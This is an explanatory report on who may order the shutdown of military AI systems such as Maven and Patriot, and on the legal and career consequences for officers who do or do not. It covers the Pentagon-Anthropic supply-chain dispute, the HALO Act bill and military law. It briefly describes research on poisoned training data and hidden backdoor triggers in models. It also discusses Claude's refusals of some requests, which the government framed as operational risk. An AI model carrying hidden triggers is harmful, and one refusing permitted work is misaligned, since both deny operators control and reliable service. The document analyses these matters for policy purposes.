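# Accountability and career consequences for officials who authorise the shutdown of military AI systems

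## What a shutdown decision involves

Some military AI systems, including certain air defence batteries and drones, can select and attack a target with little or no human action. Others sort intelligence, propose targets or plan the movement of supplies, and people decide what to do with the results. A shutdown is any human order that stops either kind of system, whether for a few seconds or permanently.

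An official deciding whether to shut down a military AI system can err by disabling a working system that other people need or by leaving on a faulty one that then does harm. Either mistake can cause deaths and can lead to an investigation, a mark on the official's personnel record or the end of their career.

### How far armed forces rely on AI

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense. It combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps, and flags possible targets for commanders to consider. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports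 that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on upwards of 13,000 targets during the campaign, in a *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress (Stanley, 2026).

Those numbers come largely from officials who run or promote the programme. They cover strikes but not mistakes, and they do not show how many of the targets the software found. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites tend to come from lists that the US military has compiled over decades.

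Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an example of how an advanced system of this kind would work. Analysts ask the software for targets in an area. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, this time allowing only forces already on station, and the new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make the final decision, but they choose from options the software has already narrowed.

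Maven has also spread to work far from the front. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. When the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a Maven application had replaced the service's manual process for situation reports. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, one tool built on Maven summarises the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official there said this used to take four to five hours of staff time, though The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* cautions that the account rests on a single interview.

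The human role in targeting may shrink further. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the text found that it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a human initiates the action. If that changes, stopping the machine will become a larger part of the human's job.

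### Four acts that share one name

People use "shutdown" for acts that differ greatly in what they cost and in how easily anyone can undo them.

The smallest shutdown decision is to abort a single engagement. One example comes from the Patriot air defence system, which the US Army fielded in 1984, long before today's AI. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. An abort takes effect at once and leaves the battery running for the next threat. But if the object on the screen really was an incoming missile, the crew may have no time for a second shot.

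Some weapons have no abort function, so the last chance to stop them is before launch. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which AI guided a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones were looking for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all three.

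Standby keeps an automated weapon powered but prevents it from engaging without a further human step. A Patriot unit can put its launchers in standby while the rest of the system stays in automatic mode, and the system cannot fire until someone returns a launcher to ready status. The unit can no longer respond immediately, which may matter a good deal when a ballistic missile is approaching. Because a single order reverses standby, an officer can also enable the system to fire without intending to. In 2003 an officer who meant only to prepare his launchers ordered them back to ready, and the system shot down a US Navy F-18.

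Withdrawing a system or model from a unit or a whole service is slower and usually goes through administrators. On 17 April 2025 the US Army blocked NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built for military staff, from its networks. Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "It was my decision to make the call." He cited security, unclear guidance to users, record-keeping and doubts about who would keep paying for it. A replacement arrived weeks later. An administrator can lift such a block, but by then users' work and the funding may have moved elsewhere.

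The largest step an official can take is to cut off software that many units depend on. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An order to switch it off would interrupt targeting, transport planning and routine reporting at the same time, and units might have no older tool to go back to. The loss would begin within minutes. Recovery could be as quick if the software were intact and only access had to be restored, but replacing a component takes far longer. Common Dreams reported that in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed up to six months for the move to another supplier.

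A system can also fall out of use without any order. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators bypass systems they do not trust. The effect may resemble a withdrawal, but nobody has made a decision that a superior could later hold them accountable for.

### Needless and missed shutdowns

A needless shutdown disables a system that was working properly. Suppose a colonel suspends a targeting tool because its list of proposed targets has doubled overnight. Technicians later find that the list was accurate, because the enemy had moved dozens of rocket launchers into the area.

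In a missed shutdown, an official leaves a faulty system on and it later causes harm. Suppose instead that the colonel keeps the tool running, and that the target list had doubled because someone loaded an outdated map. One of the new targets is a clinic, and a strike destroys it.

A colonel deciding whether to shut down a military AI system sees a list twice its usual length, whether the system is faulty or working properly. Whether a shutdown is needless or necessary depends on the system's true condition, which she may have no way to establish in time. She can therefore decide carefully and still order a needless shutdown or miss a necessary one. The faults that worry researchers most would make her task harder still. In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list corrupted training data, whose effects are difficult to detect afterwards, and hidden tampering that leaves a model behaving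 normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed these faults in experiments, but in the memo they do not claim that the faults have occurred in a fielded military system.

### Four questions about one colonel

Suppose that, in the needless shutdown, the colonel suspends the tool at midnight for twelve hours. At dawn, one of the launchers the tool had listed fires on a nearby base and kills three soldiers. People will ask several questions about her, and the answers may conflict.

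Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a general calls in an officer who authorised a shutdown. She shows him the doubled list, the message she sent to the technicians and the time they replied. If he accepts her account and closes the matter, she has been fully accountable without suffering any penalty.

Blame is the judgement by superiors, investigators or the public that a person is at fault, whether or not she broke a rule. The soldiers' families may blame the colonel whatever the general concludes, and so may colleagues who had relied on the tool. The attitudes of senior leaders also matter. In a speech on removing obstacles to military AI, Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI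 Development*. He was talking about data sharing, testing and contracting, not officers who halt a system in the field, but an officer who heard him could reasonably wonder how her superiors would regard a pause that turned out to be unnecessary.

Legal liability depends on whether she broke a legal rule that a court or other authority can enforce with a penalty. If she had the authority to suspend the tool and took reasonable care, she may not be liable, despite the three deaths. If she had defied a lawful order to keep it running, she might be liable even if the tool had turned out to be faulty.

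Moral responsibility concerns what an official who suspends an AI tool deserves, given what she knew and could do. Honest doubt about a strange list counts in her favour. If she suspended the tool to embarrass the rival who had championed it, she did wrong, even if nobody ever learns her motive.

The example is simple because one person made one decision. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, notes that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the process. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as systems become more autonomous, authority spreads among designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who caused a given result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement in which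 AI helped choose the target or recommend force. That would help after a bad strike, but not obviously after a shutdown, because a tool that is switched off produces no engagement for which to name someone.

### Why one error leaves more evidence than the other

When a system stays on and people die, the deaths leave visible evidence and people demand an explanation. During the Iran campaign, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed, by Albergotti's account, more than 150 people. Critics quickly blamed AI, and some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon on whether AI had played a part. Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school.

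Visible harm prompts a search for a cause, but investigators may not find it. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a commentary critical of military AI, says that the Pentagon could not determine whether AI had been involved in certain 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians. Commanders may also judge the results of an attack through the same data systems that informed it, according to Annett and Giordano. Some failures to shut down a system will therefore be mistaken for ordinary wartime errors.

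Harm that a shutdown prevents is much harder to see. Suppose that, in the version of the story with the outdated map, the colonel suspends the tool. The clinic stays open the next morning and nobody has a reason to investigate. To prove that she saved it, someone would have to run the tool again on that night's data and find the clinic on its list. Good records would make that possible, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping them. But the investigator would also have to show that the analysts, the lawyer and the commander would all have let the strike go ahead, which cannot be proved from logs.

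The drawbacks of her decision, by contrast, are easy to count. Staff worked through the night by hand, and some genuine targets escaped. These drawbacks look much the same whether the tool was faulty or sound, so without a technical examination a justified shutdown can be mistaken for a needless one. The exceptions are mostly aborted engagements. If a crew aborts a missile and the aircraft it was chasing lands safely at a friendly base, everyone can see that the abort was justified.

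Web and news searches in 2026 found no public case of superiors punishing, rewarding or otherwise formally judging an officer for shutting down a modern military AI system. The closest case is Chiulli's block on NIPRGPT, for which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported neither a penalty nor a reward. It is a weak test because he removed an office chatbot in peacetime and had a replacement on the way. The lack of cases does not show that such officers are safe, because armed forces may settle these matters privately and heavy dependence on AI is recent. Any account of what would happen to the colonel therefore has to draw on law and policy, the record of older automated weapons, experiments about blame, and the rules that protect people who stop work in other dangerous occupations.

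## Who may order a shutdown

In the United States, an operator can break off an attack under weapons policy, a commander can take a tool away from her own staff under ordinary command authority, a network official can bar software from military computers under computer-security rules, and the defence secretary can exclude a supplier under procurement law. No single public rule connects these powers, and a colonel who doubts her target list has only one of them.

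### Operators and the weapons directive

The main US text on stopping an automated weapon is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has already selected. Some autonomous weapons, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode, are also "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can terminate an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

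The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. An operator can therefore switch off functions of the weapon she is operating, but the directive gives her no authority over the same weapon in another unit. It leaves unit procedures to specify whom she must tell.

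The Pentagon's *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in February 2020, cover every AI capability the department uses, not only weapons. The "governable" principle commits the department to building in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is an instruction to engineers, and a design team can satisfy it by providing a switch without anyone deciding who may use it. The principle also depends on somebody knowing that the behaviour is unintended, which the colonel cannot tell from a list twice its usual length.

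The 2020 principle may be the only one of these rules that applies to her. Her tool proposes targets that people then strike with other weapons, so it is probably not a "weapon system" under the directive.

The 2023 directive may also be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, and any rule in the 2023 version may have changed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should know about any change.

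The memorandum sets only general aims for the new version, which must ensure that the department adopts AI carefully and that the systems fit within the existing chain of command. These aims do not settle whether operators keep their deactivation procedures. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the department's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the department widened its definition of a weapon system to include targeting software, users of that software would gain shutdown procedures that they now lack.

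The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, suggests that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same report, a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. But a directive written for current practice might not give enough authority to an operator whose only remaining task is to watch and intervene.

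### Commanders

A commander can do more than an operator because she directs everyone in her unit. US air defence doctrine gives commanders specific orders for stopping fire. Under "cease fire", crews stop shooting at an aircraft but keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and destroy any missiles in flight if possible. A higher headquarters usually controls when a battery's launchers may fire, because friendly pilots and neighbouring batteries depend on knowing this. A battery commander who takes launchers out of action must tell that headquarters at once.

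Public doctrine does not seem to offer equivalent orders for software that proposes targets. The colonel can tell her staff to stop using the tool, because she decides how they work, unless a superior has ordered them to use it. She cannot stop neighbouring brigades from using it. If the fault lies in a shared map, they will keep receiving the same bad targets until someone warns them, and no public rule requires her to do so. It would be prudent for her to tell her own superior and every unit that relies on her staff's work.

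The accountability clause in the White House memorandum covers a limited set of duties. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. Commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The clause would plainly cover a commander who left on a system that unlawfully monitored American citizens, but not one who left on a system that put a foreign clinic on a target list, although the law of war would still apply to her. It was not written for a commander deciding whether to halt a faulty weapon. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, makes a different criticism, that the protections are weak, and calls the civil-liberties language "lip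 service".

The White House memorandum also requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean switching a system off, but it could also mean retraining the model or narrowing its tasks. A system that nobody could stop quickly would therefore arguably meet the definition if engineers could adjust it over a week. The 2020 principle is firmer because it mentions deactivation. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and recovering from technical malfunctions, but no operative clause in the public text uses the term. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

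### Network and programme officials

Before software runs on a US military network, a senior person called the authorising official has to accept the security risk. The same official can withdraw that acceptance. Under the federal risk-management framework on which the Pentagon based its own rules, a system already in operation must halt if the official denies it authorisation. The official informs the system's owner and reports the decision to other senior officials. The authorising official has much broader power than a commander, because the decision can remove a tool from every unit on the network.

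The framework is poorly suited to a tool that makes bad recommendations, because it deals mainly with hacking, data leaks and loss of service. A model can recommend the wrong building as a target even when its connection is secure, and an authorising official may lack both the battlefield information to notice the error and a clear mandate to act on it. Security was among Chiulli's reasons for blocking NIPRGPT from the Army's networks, and nobody had to decide whether the chatbot's answers were good enough for combat.

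The rules for military software are changing quickly. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, effective 8 September. The White House memorandum also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, including "implementation and reporting requirements". Those requirements could include a duty to report shutdowns, though the memorandum does not require one.

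A programme manager oversees the development and upkeep of a system. She can withhold an update, return a faulty version to the contractor or have the previous version restored. If someone has loaded an outdated map, her office may be the only one that can correct it for every user. But she answers to acquisition officials, while the people who notice the fault answer to commanders, so a report of the fault has to pass from one hierarchy to the other before she can act.

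She cannot cancel the contract either. Federal procurement rules give that power to a contracting officer, who can also order a company to stop work for 90days. Even then, a copy of the software already installed on military servers may keep running without the company's help.

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials, among them the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review certain autonomous weapons before development, and a similar panel reviews them again before fielding. The directive sets out no matching procedure for withdrawal, so an officer who wants a weapon withdrawn has to persuade someone with general authority over it.

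### The defence secretary and the supplier

The defence secretary can order the whole department to stop using a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets him exclude a supplier that poses a risk to national security. He normally has to notify the company and Congress, but can delay notifying the company in urgent cases. Hegseth used this power in March 2026 against Anthropic, whose model Claude was then in use for targeting inside Maven. The dispute was partly over money and politics, but the underlying question was whether the officials who use a model in war or the company that makes it should control its shutdown.

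Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the appeal court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

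That removal was a very large shutdown, and Hegseth ordered it for reasons other than a malfunction. As secretary, he made the determination, the chief information officer set the timetable, and units then had to find replacements.

A supplier can obstruct a military use without switching anything off. Anthropic's contract prohibited some uses, and the company had trained Claude to refuse certain requests. Each refusal is in effect a very small shutdown that nobody in the chain of command has ordered. In principle, the company could also change how a later version behaved. The government was troubled by all three possibilities. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's lawyers cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic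 had said would breach its terms of use. They warned that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

The evidence was modest. The examples were a refusal to help researchers and an objection to a planned operation, and neither shows Anthropic refusing help in combat, sabotaging an operation under way or disabling a system that troops were using. The government's supporters reply that the power is dangerous even if no company has abused it. In a statement on the related California case, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public.

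Anthropic's case starts with the two uses of Claude it would not permit. Amodei feared that the military would use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Unlike a hidden switch, the restrictions were in the contract, where the department could read them before it came to depend on Claude. The government's response also went well beyond replacing a tool. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the president and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The judge called the record supporting those actions "slim".

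Two federal courts have reached different results. In August the California court ruled against the government over a designation that Hegseth made under a separate defence procurement statute. On 25 September a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold his action under the 2018 act. Steptoe explains that the appeal judges did not dispute the California court's view that the procurement statute requires a bad motive, or its finding that Anthropic had none. They held that the 2018 act requires no such motive, so a reasonable fear that Claude might prove unreliable was enough. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

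The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work, but ETV Bharat notes that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the September ruling may well not be final.

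The judges have so far deferred greatly to the secretary. When the appeal court refused to suspend his decision in April, it contrasted financial harm to one company with judges managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Their deference to a cabinet member using a power that Congress gave him would not obviously protect a colonel who suspends a tool on her own judgement.

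The White House memorandum addressed the underlying question while the litigation continued. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend, or to modify one materially without the government's knowledge and approval. It is not entirely clear whether the exception for government approval applies only to modifications or to everything in the sentence. If it applies only to modifications, a supplier must have no means of disabling a system. If it applies to everything, a supplier could keep such a means but use it only with approval. On either reading, agencies bear the obligation, and it covers what a supplier is able to do, not merely what it has promised.

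Troops under fire benefit because a company's executives cannot cut off a tool in the middle of a battle. The drawback arises when the company is the first to find a fault. Under the stricter reading, an Anthropic engineer who discovered that a fielded model confuses clinics with barracks could warn the government but could not stop the model. The memorandum does not identify an official who must receive her warning.

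The memorandum also makes it easier to drop a supplier than to keep one. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Terminating the contract requires no such report, even if losing the software disrupts an operation.

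### A bill that names a commander

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, introduced in the US Senate on 8 June, is the clearest attempt to assign these decisions to a specific person. It would require the defence secretary to identify a "designated commander" for every engagement, or class of engagements, involving an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. That officer would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" and would be accountable under military and international law regardless of how much the AI had contributed.

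The bill's definition of the designated commander may give the job to the wrong officer. The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who has operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general in charge of a large region, who would learn of a fault long after the battery crew did. The phrase "operational or administrative" could also describe two different officers, since one headquarters often directs a unit in combat while another trains and equips it. The bill does not resolve this, though the rules it would require the secretary to write on command hierarchy might.

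Its termination provisions are more practical. Operators must have "clear procedures" to activate, terminate and disable all of a weapon's functions. The weapon must report its status, including the quality of its data, in real time or close to it. This would help a crew decide whether to trust the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within its permitted time, area and set of targets, it must stop until the operator and commander have assessed what went wrong and what needs to change. A drone that loses communications may not select new targets.

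Much of this already appears in Directive 3000.09, but a secretary can rewrite a directive without the act of Congress needed to amend a statute. The bill would also hold weapons to the 2020 ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a later revision of the principles could not remove the promise of deactivation.

The U.S. Senate bill contains one outright duty to shut systems down. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would then have another 180 days to review the weapons already in use. He would have to "immediately cease all use" of any he could not certify as compliant. But two other provisions would give some support to a secretary who wished to keep such a weapon running. The plan he must send to Congress at the same time has to include any justification for continuing to use the weapon in the meantime, and a separate clause requires regular reports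 on non-compliant weapons still in the field.

The bill would give little protection to a person who used the termination procedures. Its whistleblower section covers personnel who "report concerns" about AI to oversight officials, with confidentiality in most cases. The section would cover the colonel if she wrote to an inspector general about the doubled list and left the tool running but, at least on its plain wording, not if she suspended the tool and told nobody outside her chain of command. No other clause expressly protects an operator or commander from punishment for a needless shutdown.

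The bill's records would help her only indirectly. Weapons would have to preserve data on target selection and operators' actions in enough detail for review after an engagement. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would run a central repository of operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour. The repository would probably include a shutdown that exposed a fault, and other units could learn from it. But a precautionary shutdown of a weapon that proved sound might not count as an incident, so the repository could fail to show how often careful officers stop a working system.

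The colonel's tool might fall outside most of the bill, whose design rules exempt systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The bill does cover weapons that use AI to generate or rank targets, so lawyers could argue over whether it applies to software closely linked to a weapon. Another exemption is for some defences against incoming missiles and drones, when there is no time for a person to approve each shot and deaths are not reasonably foreseeable.

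The HALO Act went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which also drafts the Senate version of the annual defence authorisation bill. Members often turn separate proposals into law by adding them to that larger bill, so some of the Act's clauses are more likely to pass as part of the fiscal 2027 defence bill than through the Act itself.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain comes closer than the United States to naming a responsible official for AI in general. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy covers software as well as weapons, and builds on principles from 2022 that call for clearly established human responsibility, "with clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. It has each defence organisation appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee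 how it applies the rules, so a British officer worried about a system would know which office to contact. But the senior officer's role is mainly governance, and does not make her the person who decides whether a brigade should stop using a targeting tool.

NATO's *Principles of Responsible Use*, which allies adopted in 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's. Under "governability", AI applications must allow people to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO leaves each ally to decide who takes those steps. In a joint operation, a Danish officer and an American one might use the same software under different national rules, and one might stop it while the other carried on.

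States discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed non-binding guiding principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and armed forces operate such systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control". A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even a binding agreement would place its duties on states, and each state would still have to choose which officer gives the order to stop.

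### Where nobody in particular holds the power

The largest gap concerns shared software that gives bad advice. The colonel, the authorising official, the programme manager and the defence secretary together have the power to stop it, but none of the US texts gives any one of them the specific job of halting it for every unit when a user reports a dangerous fault. The secretary is unlikely to hear about a problem with one brigade's target list in time to act.

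A related gap arises when several programmes use the same model. A fault in the model could affect a targeting tool, a logistics planner and an intelligence summariser at once, each with a different manager. The model's maker would be best placed to notice the shared fault, but the White House memorandum aims to prevent the maker from switching anything off by itself. The memorandum also asks agencies to make models available across the national security enterprise, so more programmes are likely to share a model.

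Restarting a system raises the same difficulty. The Patriot shootdown of 2003 followed an order to take launchers off standby, so switching a system back on can be as dangerous as leaving it on. The U.S. Senate bill would require an assessment before a weapon that had stopped by itself could resume an engagement, but it has no equivalent rule for a weapon that a person has stopped. If a colonel suspends a tool for twelve hours, a superior or the next shift may therefore turn it back on before the technicians have replied.

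## How law divides responsibility for the decision

An officer with clear authority to shut a system down can still face prosecution for doing so, or for failing to. The risk depends mainly on what orders he had, how careful he was and who died.

Suppose a captain commands an air-defence battery that protects an American base abroad. AI software classifies the aircraft on its radar, and the battery is in automatic mode. One evening the software labels two friendly transport planes as enemy cruise missiles, and the crew aborts both engagements. The captain then puts the launchers in standby and tells his headquarters. Forty minutes later a real cruise missile hits a barracks and kills eleven soldiers. Technicians find that the software was working properly. Both planes had broken transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft as friendly, so the shutdown was needless.

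Now suppose he leaves the battery in automatic mode. At 10.40 it shoots down an airliner with 160 people on board, and technicians trace all three errors to a software fault. This time he has missed a necessary shutdown, although he knew the same things at ten o'clock in both versions.

### Military offences

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law for US service members. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, from the US Department of Defense (2023), explains what prosecutors must prove for each offence and sets the heaviest sentence. A 2024 edition has replaced it, but the main limits for Article 92 appear to be unchanged, judging by a defence lawyer's summary, Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*. The offences closest to the captain's case are these:

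| Offence | State of mind | Heaviest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfully disobeying a superior officer (Article 90) | Intentional defiance of a known order | Death in time of war, otherwise 5 years |
| Violating a general order or regulation (Article 92) | No knowledge of the order needed | 2 years |
| Failing to obey another lawful order (Article 92) | Actual knowledge of the order | 6 months |
| Dereliction of duty through neglect (Article 92) | Lack of reasonable care | 3 months, or 18 if death or grievous injury results |
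| Wilful dereliction of duty (Article 92) | Intent | 6 months, or 2 years if death or grievous injury results |
| Endangering a command before the enemy (Article 99) | Disobedience, neglect or intentional misconduct | Death |
| Involuntary manslaughter (Article 119) | Culpable negligence | 10 years |

A general court-martial can also dismiss an officer from the service.

Disobedience is the simplest charge to prove. Under Article 90, a prosecutor must show that a superior commissioned officer gave the captain a lawful command, that the captain knew the officer was his superior, and that he wilfully disobeyed. The command must be specific and addressed to him personally. If a major at headquarters had radioed him at nine o'clock and told him to keep his launchers ready until morning, putting them in standby would be disobedience, however sincerely he believed that the system was dangerous.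 A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and under the manual, conscience does not excuse disobeying it. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, but an order to keep a doubtful system running would rarely be patently illegal.

The prosecutor would not have to prove that the shutdown was unreasonable or that it hurt anyone. The captain would have disobeyed the order even if he had been right about the software. His best course would have been to call the major, describe the two false identifications and ask for the order to be changed.

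If the captain had only a standing order to keep the battery ready, the charge would fall under Article 92. Ignorance of that order is no defence if it is a general order or regulation. Under the manual, though, rules that only offer guidance may not be enforceable under Article 92. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principle about deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways reads more like guidance than an order, so a prosecutor probably could not use it against the captain for leaving his battery on.

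The major's order would help the captain's defence in the airliner version. Under US military law, obedience to an order is a defence unless the subordinate knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known it. An order to stay ready therefore gives the captain some protection if he leaves the battery on, but puts him at legal risk if he shuts it down.

When nobody has given a direct order, dereliction of duty is the more likely charge. The prosecutor must show that the captain had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through inefficiency that had no reasonable excuse. The duty may come from a treaty, statute, regulation, order, standard operating procedure or custom of the service.

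A prosecutor can easily identify a duty in the needless shutdown, because the captain's job was to defend the base. For the airliner, the prosecutor must show that the captain had a duty to stop the battery. If the unit's written procedures required standby after two false identifications, the case is straightforward. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to rely on custom or on a general duty to take care with weapons. Since Directive 3000.09 leaves unit procedures to the units, the captain's legal exposure could depend on what his battalion wrote in its manual.

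Many honest errors do not amount to dereliction, because neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same or similar circumstances. A captain who shut the system down after two false identifications, informed headquarters, called the technicians and put a crew on manual watch would have a strong defence, even with eleven dead. His defence would be much weaker if he had told nobody, or had left the launchers in standby for hours after the technicians cleared the software. In the airliner version, he could point out that the crew had caught both earlier mistakes and that the base was expecting an attack.

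The manual also protects people who try hard but lack the ability. Its example is a recruit who practises earnestly with a rifle and still fails to qualify. In *United States v. Nelson*, the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals quoted this rule on "ineptitude" and considered when an accused is entitled to have a jury told about it. The test is whether the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find in the accused's favour. An experienced battery commander would find it hard to claim ineptitude, though the claim might be more plausible if his unit had received new AI software the week before with an afternoon's training.

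Luck still affects the sentence. The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction rises from three months to eighteen if someone dies, even though the prosecutor need not show any intent to cause death. If two captains were equally careless but a missile happened to kill someone in only one case, that captain would face a maximum six times as long.

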